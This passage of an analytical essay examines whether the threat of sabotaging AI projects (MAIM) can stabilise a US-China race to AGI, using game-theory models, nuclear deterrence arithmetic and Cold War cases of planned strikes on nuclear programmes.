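Nuclear weapons raise the expected cost of attacking. In the first row of the table, any war cost of 4 or more would prevent the attack. If a nuclear war would cost 100, ten times the value of the prize, a three per cent chance of causing one would raise the expected cost from 1 to 4. Fearon's 1995 theory explains why a declining state might attack rather than wait. Nuclear weapons may make waiting less dangerous, if he is right in his 2025 chapter on AGI that they limit what a rival could gain from superior AI. The declining state would have no reason to attack if it received the whole of this year's prize and expected to keep even a third of the prize permanently.

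### Models of the race itself

In the example above, only the declining state has a real decision to make. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race between two identical countries. Each chooses a baseline or an accelerated pace of development without knowing the other's choice, and accelerating means giving less attention to risk. One country will develop AGI first and receive *A*, and the other will receive *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war.

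Each country accelerates whatever the other does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the expected gain from being the only country to accelerate. When this gain exceeds the cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate although both would be better off if neither did. When the cost is larger, the game has two Nash equilibria, pairs of choices that neither country would gain by abandoning alone. In one, both countries keep to the baseline, and in the other, both accelerate.

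Abraham and colleagues write the payoffs as letters rather than numbers. If *A* were 100, *B* were 20 and *x* were 0.25, for example, the expected gain from accelerating alone would be 20.

| Choices | Payoffs if c = 10 | Payoffs if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 70 for the faster, 30 for the slower | 50 for the faster, 10 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

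Accelerating is the best reply to an accelerating rival in both columns. This result assumes that a second racer adds no danger, so a country gains no safety by holding back once its rival has sped up. Abraham and colleagues list this as an assumption that later work could change. If a second racer added more than 20 to each country's cost, the best reply to an accelerating rival would be to keep to the baseline. With *c* at 30, the only equilibrium would then be for both countries to do so.

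A second version of the model has many rounds. In each, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries collect some returns from ordinary AI progress. Let *C* be a country's return per round when both keep to the baseline, and *F* its return when it alone accelerates. If each country has to choose one pace and stick to it, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

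With the payoffs in the first column, the term in square brackets is 10. The payoff per round from restraint must then exceed the payoff from accelerating alone by about 0.5 if AGI has a five per cent chance of arriving in each round, and by 10 if the chance is 50 per cent. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, which is also when the fear of a rival would be greatest. Even the smaller requirement may be hard to meet, because companies that release better models sooner probably earn more in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain if countries can detect acceleration and punish it by accelerating in return. If AGI is far enough away, their payoffs per round then need only be higher when both are slow than when both are fast.

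Neither version includes an attack, so the model explains why countries might race but doesn't test MAIM. One way to add sabotage is to let it reduce the lone racer's chance of being first. With *c* at 10, the prisoner's dilemma disappears once that chance falls from 75 per cent to below 62.5 per cent, so sabotage could remove the dilemma without being nearly certain to succeed. But mutual acceleration would still be an equilibrium, and each country would need reason to believe the other was slowing down too.

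In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) first models the United States and China as playing a single round of a prisoner's dilemma in which each can sabotage the other. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, and finds that each makes the competition less stable. Conditions for cooperation could appear when he adds dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology.

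Root's first result supports the prediction that rivals would sabotage each other, but it counts against the hope that the threat alone would be enough, because sabotage never happens when deterrence succeeds. A single-round game is also a poor test of deterrence, because nobody can retaliate later. And sabotage is dominant only under the assumption that hurting a peaceful rival is worth more than cooperating with it. A government that expected to gain more from its rival's AI, for instance through trade, than it feared to lose would have no such incentive.

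The two RAND studies also differ on the effect of repetition. It can support cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model, but it adds to the instability in Root's. Standard results on repeated games show that patient players can cooperate if they expect the game to continue, but cooperation is not guaranteed, because mutual hostility usually remains an equilibrium too.

### Whether MAIM has a stable equilibrium

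Some critics claim that MAD has a stable equilibrium but MAIM does not. Under MAD, neither state attacks because an attacker can expect ruin. Under MAIM, they argue, a state will always gamble on superintelligence because the prize could be unlimited, while sabotage is uncertain and its victim loses only a project.

Taken literally, the claim is false, because John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium if players can choose at random among their moves. The critics argue that mutual restraint isn't an equilibrium under MAIM, and they get this result by assuming the prize is infinite. Any chance of an infinite gain outweighs any finite loss, so even certain nuclear retaliation against everything a state has would not deter it, as long as its project had some chance of surviving. MAD would also fail if the prize for a successful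 first strike were infinite, so the assumption can't show that MAD is stable and MAIM isn't.

With finite payoffs, whether the threat of sabotage deters racing depends on the payoffs and on how likely sabotage is to work. Hendrycks and colleagues describe preventive sabotage as a response to a bid for dominance, so it makes sense to let the leading state move first. Suppose that it can race to superintelligence, which is worth 100 minus 10 for the effort, or follow a slower route worth 40. Its rival sees the choice and decides whether to attempt sabotage, which has a 60 per cent chance of working. If the rival attempts sabotage, racing is worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to the leader. The leader therefore prefers the slower route, as long as the rival would not sabotage that too. Sabotage needs only a better than 50 per cent chance of working to deter the leader here, because racing means giving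 up the slower route. In the earlier example, where restraint was worth nothing, it needed more than a 90 per cent chance.

The rival's incentives also matter. Suppose it would lose 100 if the leader reached superintelligence by racing and 30 if the leader took the slower route. Sabotage would reduce these losses by an average of 60 and 18, respectively. If the rival expects to lose 20 from an attempt, including the risk of retaliation, it will sabotage a race but tolerate the slower route, which makes restraint an equilibrium.

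If the attempt costs 70, the rival would not carry out its threat, so the leader races. This resembles Mazarr's objection that the threat isn't credible. If the attempt costs only 10, the rival attacks the slower project too. Restraint then gives the leader an expected payoff of only 16, so it races and hopes the rival fails to stop it.

Restraint therefore requires the cost of sabotage to be between 18 and 60. The cost must be low enough for the threat to be believable but high enough that the rival would not sabotage everything. The rival must also be able to tell a race from slower work, or it will treat both the same way. MAIM can have a stable equilibrium, but whether it would have one in practice depends on payoffs that nobody has measured.

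### What leaders would have to believe

Governments act on the payoffs they expect. Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues argues that deterrence and stability depend less on the true rate of progress towards AGI and the true effects of reaching it than on what leaders expect. The race to AGI can cause a war only if leaders have a motive for using force and deterrence fails.

A state can have a motive to attack without being confident that it will decline. In the first row of the worked example, the declining state was certain that its chance of winning would collapse. Suppose instead that it thinks a collapse is only possible, and otherwise expects the balance to stay even. If it receives the whole of this year's prize, it will attack once it puts the probability of a collapse above one in six.

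Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine which conditions push leaders towards such an attack. The newsletter Import AI discusses a later version of this RAND work, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, in which the odds of an attack depend on four beliefs about AGI:

- it will cause explosive economic growth,
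- it will give its owner a decisive military advantage,
- the change will be rapid, and
- whoever gets there first will keep the gains.

Each belief corresponds to a part of the worked example. Explosive growth increases the prize, so the same losses from war look smaller by comparison. A decisive military advantage lowers the other state's future chance of winning. Rapid change leaves no time for a series of small bargains, and if gains last, a state that falls behind can't expect to recover. A government that doubted any of the four would have a weaker reason to attack.

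Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a preventive war is more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The leader also faces the commitment problem if others are catching up, even though the state that is behind has more to fear. Suppose the leader's chance of winning a war is 0.9 now and will fall to 0.5. Fighting now is worth 8 to it, and the best peaceful offer is worth 4.6, so it gains 3.4 from attacking, compared with 3 for the laggard in the original example. However, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly after 1945, so a strong incentive in a model does not guarantee a war.

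Patell and Guest study the opposite problem of how the United States could make a promise of restraint believable. Their main concern is what they call trampling, the use of an AI-enabled advantage to threaten another country's survival. Breaking a public promise would embarrass a government, but the gains from dominance might far outweigh the embarrassment. Even a sincere promise may not last, because new leaders take office and power may change the existing ones. Patell and Guest therefore also consider measures that would make trampling difficult or impossible, such as building respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave. Some of these measures would require technology that does not exist yet.

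Partial reassurance may be enough. A rival might doubt that decisive superiority is possible, that the United States is on course to achieve it, or that the United States would use it to trample others. If the rival thought each step had an even chance given the one before, it would put the probability of all three at 12.5 per cent, which is just low enough to prevent an attack in the worked example. Patell and Guest add that a rival may expect an American lead to be temporary, in which case a promise needs to last only until the balance changes.

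Delaney applies similar reasoning to China specifically. His 25 per cent estimate for MAIM is the product of the probabilities he gives to three claims, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally.
2. China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months.
3. The United States will back down instead of risking a world war.

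Delaney puts the probabilities of the three claims at about 70, 60 and 60 per cent. On the second claim, he thinks China would go to great lengths to protect its sovereignty and would not trust the United States' promises about how it would behave once dominant. But China might fear escalation, or expect to follow closely enough behind that no decisive gap would open. The United States could also expand its projects in small steps so that no single one seemed to justify an attack. Delaney answers that vague limits can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is still more cautious than it would be if NATO countries never fired.

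On the third claim, he expects the American public to care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. But hawks might win the argument in Washington, or American officials might dismiss Chinese warnings because earlier "final warnings" led to little action.

The 25 per cent figure summarises one person's judgments and is sensitive to them. Raising all three probabilities by ten percentage points gives 39 per cent, and lowering them by ten gives 15. The second claim also requires actual attacks. If the United States slowed down because it foresaw attacks, deterrence would have worked perfectly, but the second claim would be false. Delaney recognises that the United States might choose not to race for this reason, or at least not to race visibly. His estimate mostly covers cases in which the threat alone has failed.

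Mueller gives more weight to the possibility that China would not want to attack. Its leaders might let American companies do the expensive early work, steal or copy the results, and rely on China being better at putting AI to use. Sabotage would then damage the research they hoped to exploit. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. But Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as an extension of American state power, so they may not distinguish firmly between company and government.

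Mueller adds a third way for a government to prevent an attack on its AI projects, in addition to denial and punishment. The government can make peace more attractive to the rival through reassurance and rewards. This can conflict with the other two approaches. For example, sharing technology reduces suspicion but makes the rival more capable of attacking.

Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power, because doing so could provoke the attack it fears. Import AI points out that this creates a dilemma for people who do expect AGI to transform the world. Warning governments may help them prepare, but it may also convince them that they must not let a rival build it first. Mueller doubts that the American government could lower expectations much even if it tried, since AI companies have a strong incentive to raise them to attract investment.

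## Calculations of balance: whether AI rivals can reach a stable parity

A state that expects to fall behind its rival has a reason to attack, and the more falling behind would harm it, the stronger that reason is. Falling behind can do a nuclear power little harm, because a country with a tenth of its enemy's warheads may still be able to destroy that enemy. If AI rivals could reach a balance in which falling behind mattered as little, neither would need to sabotage the other's projects to feel safe.

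### Why unequal arsenals can balance

In *Mutual Deterrence*, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara (1967) defined assured destruction as a highly reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor, even after absorbing a surprise first strike. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, officials in his department decided that destroying 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry would be enough.

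They estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads, delivered in retaliation, would kill about 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. Using 200 warheads would raise those shares only to 21 and 72 per cent, because the first hundred would already have hit the largest cities. Leitenberg (2026) notes in *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* that cities are essentially immobile, so without active defences the set of targets stays more or less constant. A country that can already destroy most of those targets gains little from more warheads, however many its rival has.

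The threshold was partly political. McNamara had first set it at 25 to 30 per cent of the population and two-thirds of industry, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011). The blog also quotes McGeorge Bundy, then the national security adviser, on why McNamara chose to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Bundy thought that Congress would find the number acceptably large and that McNamara could not have shown it was strategically necessary. The Air Force wanted between 2,400 and 10,000. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* reports that William Kaufmann, who advised McNamara, called assured destruction "a device to try to fend off the Air Force". The device worked because it set a point beyond which more weapons added little.

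Suppose that a country has 500 warheads and its enemy launches a first strike that destroys each one with probability 0.95. That would be a very effective strike. American planners in 1964 required 95 per cent damage to the highest-priority nuclear targets, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018), but the requirement doesn't show that they could have achieved it. On average, 500 × 0.05 = 25 warheads survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power 500, or about 7 in a trillion, and the chance that fewer than ten survive is about one in 6,000.

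| Warheads before the attack | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 500 | 25 | 7 in a trillion |
| 5,000 | 250 | Effectively zero |

A country with 500 warheads and a rival with 5,000 are very unequal, yet neither could attack without expecting nuclear explosions at home. The larger arsenal lets its owner aim at more targets, which may help it reach the 95 per cent. Very small arsenals are also in real danger.

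Twenty-five surviving warheads would not meet McNamara's criterion. A country would have to start with 4,000 to have 200 left after an attack that destroyed 95 percent of them. If it protected its warheads well enough for half to survive, it would need only 400, a tenth as many. But Brodie would probably have thought the threat of losing 25 cities enough to deter an attacker.

The figure of 7 in a trillion assumes that the losses are independent, so that the loss of one warhead does not make the loss of another more or less likely. Suppose instead the country puts its 500 warheads on ten submarines, 50 on each, and the enemy sinks each submarine with probability 0.95. The average number of surviving warheads is still 25, but the chance that none survives is now about 60 per cent. A breakthrough in finding submarines would be worse still, because it could expose all ten at once. If there is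 a one per cent chance that the enemy has secretly made such a breakthrough and can sink the whole fleet, the country has at least a one per cent chance of losing all its warheads, which is more than a billion times higher than 7 in a trillion.

The usual protection against an enemy breakthrough is to have several kinds of force that no single discovery would expose. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that McNamara's staff considered giving the bombers, the land-based missiles and the submarines each enough warheads to deliver 400 megatons. If the enemy had an independent one per cent chance of a breakthrough against each, its chance of breakthroughs against all three would be one in a million. AI worries strategists because a single advance in analysing sensor data might help against all three.

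### Whether superiority still mattered

Despite this arithmetic, leaders seem to have thought superiority had some value. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* summarises recent studies, which found that states constantly tried to cancel their rivals' advantages and make rival forces less likely to survive.

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Matthew Kroenig (2013) argues that a state with the larger arsenal would expect to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a higher risk of one and is more likely to get its way in a crisis. He tested this on a standard dataset of international crises and found that the superior side won more often. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter in his later book, covers 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and finds the superior state over ten times more likely to achieve its basic goals.

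Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in the same journal issue. They found that states with nuclear weapons were no more likely than other states to make successful compellent threats. They reasoned that nuclear weapons can't seize territory and that a threat to use them is hard to believe. Strictly speaking, both findings could be true, since Sechser and Fuhrmann's concerns having any nuclear weapons at all, while the other concerns having more than a rival.

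In a blog debate, Kroenig criticized their data. He wrote that almost nothing in it predicted whether a threat would succeed, and that some results in the appendix implied that weak states coerce better than strong ones. A commenter replied that the conventional balance mattered in only one of 69 statistical models. Kroenig counted seven, and added that having nuclear weapons was a significant disadvantage for the threatening state in 10 of 29 models. Another commenter suggested that weak states start disputes only when they are likely to win, which would make them look better at coercion than they are. Kroenig said that the appendix ruled this out, but the blog's editor could find nothing about it there.

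Kroenig's own result has drawn similar criticism. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed his data and found that the result disappeared under other reasonable ways of coding the cases and building the model. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, the strategist Charles Glaser argued that Kroenig had not overcome the long-standing case that superiority counts for little under MAD. The Office of the Historian's figures show why one might doubt that superiority matters. Doubling the warheads delivered raises the dead from about 37 million to about 52 million, and it is hard to imagine a leader who would risk the first loss but not the second.

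An essay from the Stimson Center notes that all such conclusions depend on a few key crises. The same countries also recur across the fifty-two pairings, so these amount to fewer than fifty-two independent observations. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) notes that some studies have found no effect, some a limited effect and others a substantial one. It suggests that different crises follow different logics, so a study's findings depend partly on which crises it includes.

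This debate has limited bearing on the comparison with AI. Kroenig's theory is about rivals that both have a secure second strike. Even if he is right, the weaker state loses some disputes but keeps its independence, whereas the fear behind MAIM is that a state weaker in AI would lose everything.

### How a lead in AI might grow or shrink

AI has no obvious equivalent of a fixed list of target cities. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* describes AI's strategic value as continuous rather than binary, with further improvements remaining useful. A lead in AI might therefore keep its value as it grows, unlike a surplus of warheads.

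How large an advantage a given lag represents depends on the speed of progress. If the follower is *L* months behind and capability doubles every *D* months, the leader's advantage is

2^(L/D).

With a four-month lag, the results are as follows.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3x |
| 4 months | 2x |
| 2 months | 4x |
| 1 month | 16x |

If both sides improve at the same steady rate, the leader's advantage stays the same. It grows if progress speeds up for both sides, because the same four-month lag then contains more doublings. It also grows if better AI speeds up the leader's research. Suppose the leader starts with a 2x advantage and doubles its capability every three months, while the follower doubles every four. After one year the advantage is 4x and the follower is eight months behind. After two years the advantage is 8x and the follower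 is a year behind.

These numbers don't translate directly into power. A system that scores 16 times higher on some measure doesn't make an army 16 times stronger, and even the present gap between the United States and China is hard to measure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. People who favour racing tend to assume that reaching some level gives a state a decisive strategic advantage over any rival below it, but that advantage may instead require a large lead, such as being at level 30 while rivals are still at level 15.

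Such a wide gap would probably be hard to open, because a follower can train its own model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation, or steal the better model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose highest level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level two or three and think reaching the top levels would take more than a few months. If extra compute and data also bring diminishing returns, advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it.

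A lead in AI would matter less in practice if the technology spread slowly. Rehman's essay for the Modern War Institute draws on the work of Jeffrey Ding, who found that technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread, and that a state's ability to adopt them at scale often mattered more than its ability to invent them. If one country were four months ahead in the laboratory but needed 24 months to turn a new system into working weapons, a rival that needed only 18 would have its weapons ready two months earlier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention a related argument by Ding and Allan Dafoe that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. In that case, the military benefit of better software would be delayed until factories could produce enough of those weapons.

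Limits on compute could also hold the leader back. AI researchers that think very fast still need chips for their experiments, and chips take time to make. But this limit may not help the follower, who usually has even fewer chips, and it may not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that if AI systems keep finding more efficient algorithms, fast progress and a large lead could follow without much new hardware.

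They have another answer to the fear of a runaway leader. A state gains a decisive strategic advantage only if it still controls its AI, and a very fast intelligence explosion makes losing control more likely. This weakens the case for racing, though it would hardly reassure a rival. In their illustrative payoffs, doubts about a decisive advantage reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as the value of mutual restraint. Racing is then no longer always the better choice, because a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. They warn that only the ranking of these numbers is meaningful.

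A lead could still compound, because the forces that close gaps work over months or years. If capability doubled every month, a follower that took four months to copy each advance would face an opponent 16 times as capable.

### Whether an AI lead could cancel a nuclear deterrent

The weaker side would be worst off if the other side's lead in AI let it attack without fear of nuclear retaliation. James Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues makes the fullest case that this will not happen.

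Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, 2 per cent of China's, and a tiny economy compared with either. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been basically helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares great-power war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where size and skill decide the result. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the prize. Even spectacular economic growth from AGI would therefore not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed one.

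Fearon argues that to change this, AGI would have to provide either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence. A first strike has to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same time. It involves thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse it. If a plan had 1,000 essential steps, each with an independent 99.9 per cent chance of working, the plan would succeed only about 37 per cent of the time. AGI might design a better plan, but it would have no data from past nuclear wars to check its estimate of the plan's chances. The defender could also add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or choose hiding places by tossing coins, whose results no intelligence can predict without information it lacks.

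A defence would face similar trouble, because some missiles can change course unpredictably and a country can deliver a bomb without a missile, for example by smuggling it in. Fearon notes that worry about American missile defences seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, China could keep missile submarines in Lake Qinghai.

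He concedes that he has no answer to an AGI that could control the minds of generals or leaders, though he thinks nuclear weapons might not be the most pressing problem in that case. He also concedes that AGI might weaken current arsenals enough to start an expensive and dangerous arms race, even if the defenders eventually restored their ability to retaliate.

Others are less confident. In the AI Frontiers essay *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Govind Pimpale argues that a large AI lead could undermine mutually assured destruction. The danger is a counterforce attack, which cripples the enemy's nuclear forces and could start and finish a great-power war within hours. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, quotes them as saying that if AI did undermine nuclear deterrence, it could make a state "unrivalled" in its ability to threaten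 and dominate others. They leave open whether AI will undermine deterrence.

The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts many of Fearon's points about each method on its own. It estimates, for instance, that the United States would need more than 1,600 space-based interceptors to stop a single North Korean missile reliably. But it argues that an attacker could combine methods, using a first strike to destroy most of the arsenal and a shield to stop the rest.

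Suppose, in the earlier example, that the first strike destroys 95 per cent of 500 warheads and the shield stops 90 per cent of the survivors. On average, 2.5 warheads get through, and the chance that none does is 8 per cent, up from 7 in a trillion without the shield. If the first strike destroys 99 per cent, that chance is 61 per cent. The attacker would still have a 39 per cent chance of losing at least one city, which ought to deter any leader who isn't desperate. The defender could also respond by doubling its arsenal to 1,000, which would cut the attacker's chance of escaping from 61 to 37 per cent if the attacker's methods worked equally well against the larger force.

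The outcome depends on whether the defender has time to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a hypothetical in which the United States acquired a modern intercontinental missile force in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. In reality, each improvement came slowly enough for the other side to adapt. AI could compress decades of such improvements into a few years.

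Rehman's essay for the Modern War Institute gives the best reason to think that defenders could keep up. AI might help a navy detect a submarine from its wake or from tiny temperature changes in the water, but it could also run underwater drones that imitate a submarine, or insert false images into a satellite feed. Both sides in Ukraine already use decoys to make each other waste ammunition. Rehman expects the contest between hiders and finders to speed up without either winning permanently, and any decisive lead to be brief and hard to assess at the time. A government that can't tell whether it is ahead has less reason to risk a first strike, but more reason to build extra weapons and spy aggressively.

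Fearon and Rehman both assume that leaders will notice how uncertain they are. A leader who trusted an AI system's forecast of victory might attack even if the forecast was wrong. A 2018 RAND study, described in *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability*, warned that the main danger was AI encouraging people to take potentially apocalyptic risks. Such predictions have a mixed record, however. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, two leading scholars warned in 2006 that the age of MAD was ending, and they were still warning of it seventeen years later.

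*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear arsenals mostly give a country time, and that what it can do with that time depends on its own AI. China could probably use the time to improve its submarines, decoys and industry, and so remain able to retaliate. Russia has a huge arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. According to the essay, Russia's economy will become obsolete and its influence will shrink until it is vulnerable to political collapse, as the Soviet Union was. Smaller nuclear powers would be in an even weaker position.

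This argument is plausible about influence but less so about survival. North Korea's economy has been far weaker than its rivals' for decades, yet its arsenal still protects it from invasion. A declining state may also threaten nuclear war more readily because it has fewer other ways to exert influence.

### Three balances compared

AI rivals could be balanced in several senses, and these make very different demands.

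| Kind of balance | What has to hold | What would upset it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal capability | Both sides have AI of similar quality | A burst of progress on one side |
| Equal vulnerability to sabotage | Each side can stop the other's project | Better security, or projects too small or scattered to hit |
| Nuclear vulnerability despite unequal AI | Each side can still retaliate | A first strike and a shield that together stop almost everything |

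Equal capability is probably the least stable balance, even though it sounds like the most stable. The two sides would have to stay level month after month, and the faster AI improves, the less of a lag they can tolerate. Parity also gives neither side a reason to stop. Kluth's column *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* observes that Washington believes it is slightly ahead and sees no reason to slow down, while Beijing, slightly behind, sees no way to ease off without losing. Making them exactly equal would not obviously change either side's reasoning.

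MAIM aims for a balance in which rivals are equally vulnerable to sabotage. Like assured destruction, this does not require equal capabilities, because a country with weaker AI may still be able to stop a stronger country's project. McNamara's planners had fixed targets, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI deterrence would be temporary because its targets change. Algorithms and chips keep improving, even without a huge number of chips in one place. As training across scattered sites also improves, developers will eventually be able to pass today's frontier without a large data centre.

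Suppose that a dangerous system requires 100,000 chips today, that the compute needed to build it falls by a factor of three each year, and that chips become twice as powerful every two years. Developers would need about 5,600 chips after two years and about 300 after four. Projects could then build the system without a large data centre, so a threat to bomb large data centres would no longer deter them.

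This calculation applies to a fixed level of capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that frontier work may continue to need large clusters, which are fairly easy to monitor. Threats against the largest projects could therefore remain useful for longer if states mainly fear a rival getting far ahead. But if they fear any system above a certain level, including one that escapes control, those threats become less useful as more groups become able to build one.

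Deterrence could also become more dangerous before it stopped working. Future AI projects may use AI to repair their own software, which would make them difficult to hack. The remaining threat would be missiles, and a government might fire them at a data centre that it wrongly believed housed a secret project. Every important government would also have to understand the arrangement and believe that the others did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether deterrence is still worth trying, because racing also risks nuclear escalation and a few years' delay would give safety research and negotiation more time.

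Mutual nuclear vulnerability despite unequal AI is the balance that requires the least from rivals. It already exists, and it can survive a large gap in AI for the same reason that it survived large gaps in warheads. It gives a weaker state some protection against conquest while it catches up, but it would not prevent that state's economic decline or stop anyone from building superintelligence or losing control of it. Governments can prolong this balance by buying decoys, quieter submarines and isolated command systems, even if they don't know exactly how far ahead a rival's AI is.

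## Historical cases: attacks on nuclear programmes before the bomb was built

Nuclear weapons alone will not stop a rival from building superintelligence, so under MAIM states threaten to attack the project itself. Since 1941, governments have bombed, sabotaged or planned to bomb other countries' nuclear programmes, usually before any weapon had been built. These cases are the closest we have to a test of MAIM, and they help show whether threatening to attack a project counts as deterrence.

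### Three tests for a threat

A threat to disable a rival's AI project could be deterrence, compellence or just advance notice of a preventive attack. Three questions help to tell which it is:

1. Has the forbidden act begun?
2. Does restraint reliably avert the attack?
3. Does the threat work only if nobody carries it out?

The first question separates deterrence from compellence. Compellence is usually harder because a government that gives in has to visibly stop something it is already doing. For AI, the answer depends on which act is forbidden. If the forbidden act is an intelligence recursion, a threat made before anyone starts one is deterrence. If it is frontier AI development in general, the threat is compellence, because the United States and China have been doing it for years.

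The second question is whether a government would be safe if it gave way, which Schelling considered necessary for a threat to work. A government that expects an attack whatever it does will carry on with its programme, and will probably speed it up.

The answer to the third question shows what the threatening state wants. Nuclear retaliation is a disaster even for the state that carries it out, since retaliating can't bring back a destroyed city. A saboteur, by contrast, wants the rival's project to stop, and a successful attack stops it, at least for a while. A state may therefore want to carry out a threat of sabotage, which makes it harder to trust its promise to leave a cooperative rival alone.

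### Great powers that held back

Until the first Soviet test in August 1949, the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union without risk of nuclear retaliation. The idea of a preventive war became widespread after 1945, according to the military historian Gian Gentile, and it influenced American planning. Leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans liked to think their country never attacked first. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to bring about peace, and the administration disowned him.

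The fear behind the debate was the commitment problem in its simplest form. The American lead was shrinking, and nobody knew what the Soviet Union would do once it was gone. But the United States had few bombs in the early years, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning western Europe. Even a country with a monopoly on one weapon risks heavy losses if its victim can retaliate in other ways. The Eisenhower administration formally rejected preventive war at the end of 1954. By then, the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device as well.

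American planning against China went further, as *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) shows from declassified files. President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be perhaps the worst event of the 1960s, and he wondered aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy China's few facilities. An April 1963 study by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reproduced in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001), listed ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests, from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on Chinese weapons plants. The range resembles the MAIM ladder, and the chiefs admitted that none of the options was sure to work.

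In 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, became the first civilian official to examine the idea of an attack in detail. He had already concluded that a nuclear-armed China would behave cautiously. He thought an attack would have some benefits, such as removing India's most immediate reason to build a bomb. But American intelligence might not have found all the sites, and China would probably rebuild underground with better air defences. He estimated that an attack would delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years. It might also provoke retaliation against Taiwan or American bases in Asia.

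Others in Washington were more worried than Johnson. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, thought that a paper based on Johnson's work "defused the issue too much". George Rathjens, an arms control official, later objected that Johnson had underestimated the danger, because the United States would suffer far more than China from losing two or three of its largest cities.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' view that letting China test a bomb was better than the United States launching an unprovoked attack alone. They left open an attack during a wider war, or a joint one with the Soviet Union. Ten days later McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, sounded out the Soviet ambassador, who took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance against either superpower. The presidential election was also near, and Johnson was running as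 the peace candidate.

China exploded its first bomb on 16 October. In August the CIA had predicted that China would not test one before the end of the year. Its analysts assumed the bomb would use plutonium, and the one reactor they had identified could not have produced enough. The bomb used enriched uranium instead. Burr and Richelson note that the plant at Lanzhou, which the analysts thought was behind schedule, had been producing suitable uranium since January. A government that relied on these estimates could have attacked the wrong site, or believed it had another year to decide.

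The disaster Kennedy feared did not happen. Mao Zedong had talked lightly about nuclear war, but China did not use its new weapon to threaten its neighbours. Burr and Richelson think the weapon may have hastened the reconciliation between Beijing and Washington, and they have little doubt that an attack would have done more harm than good.

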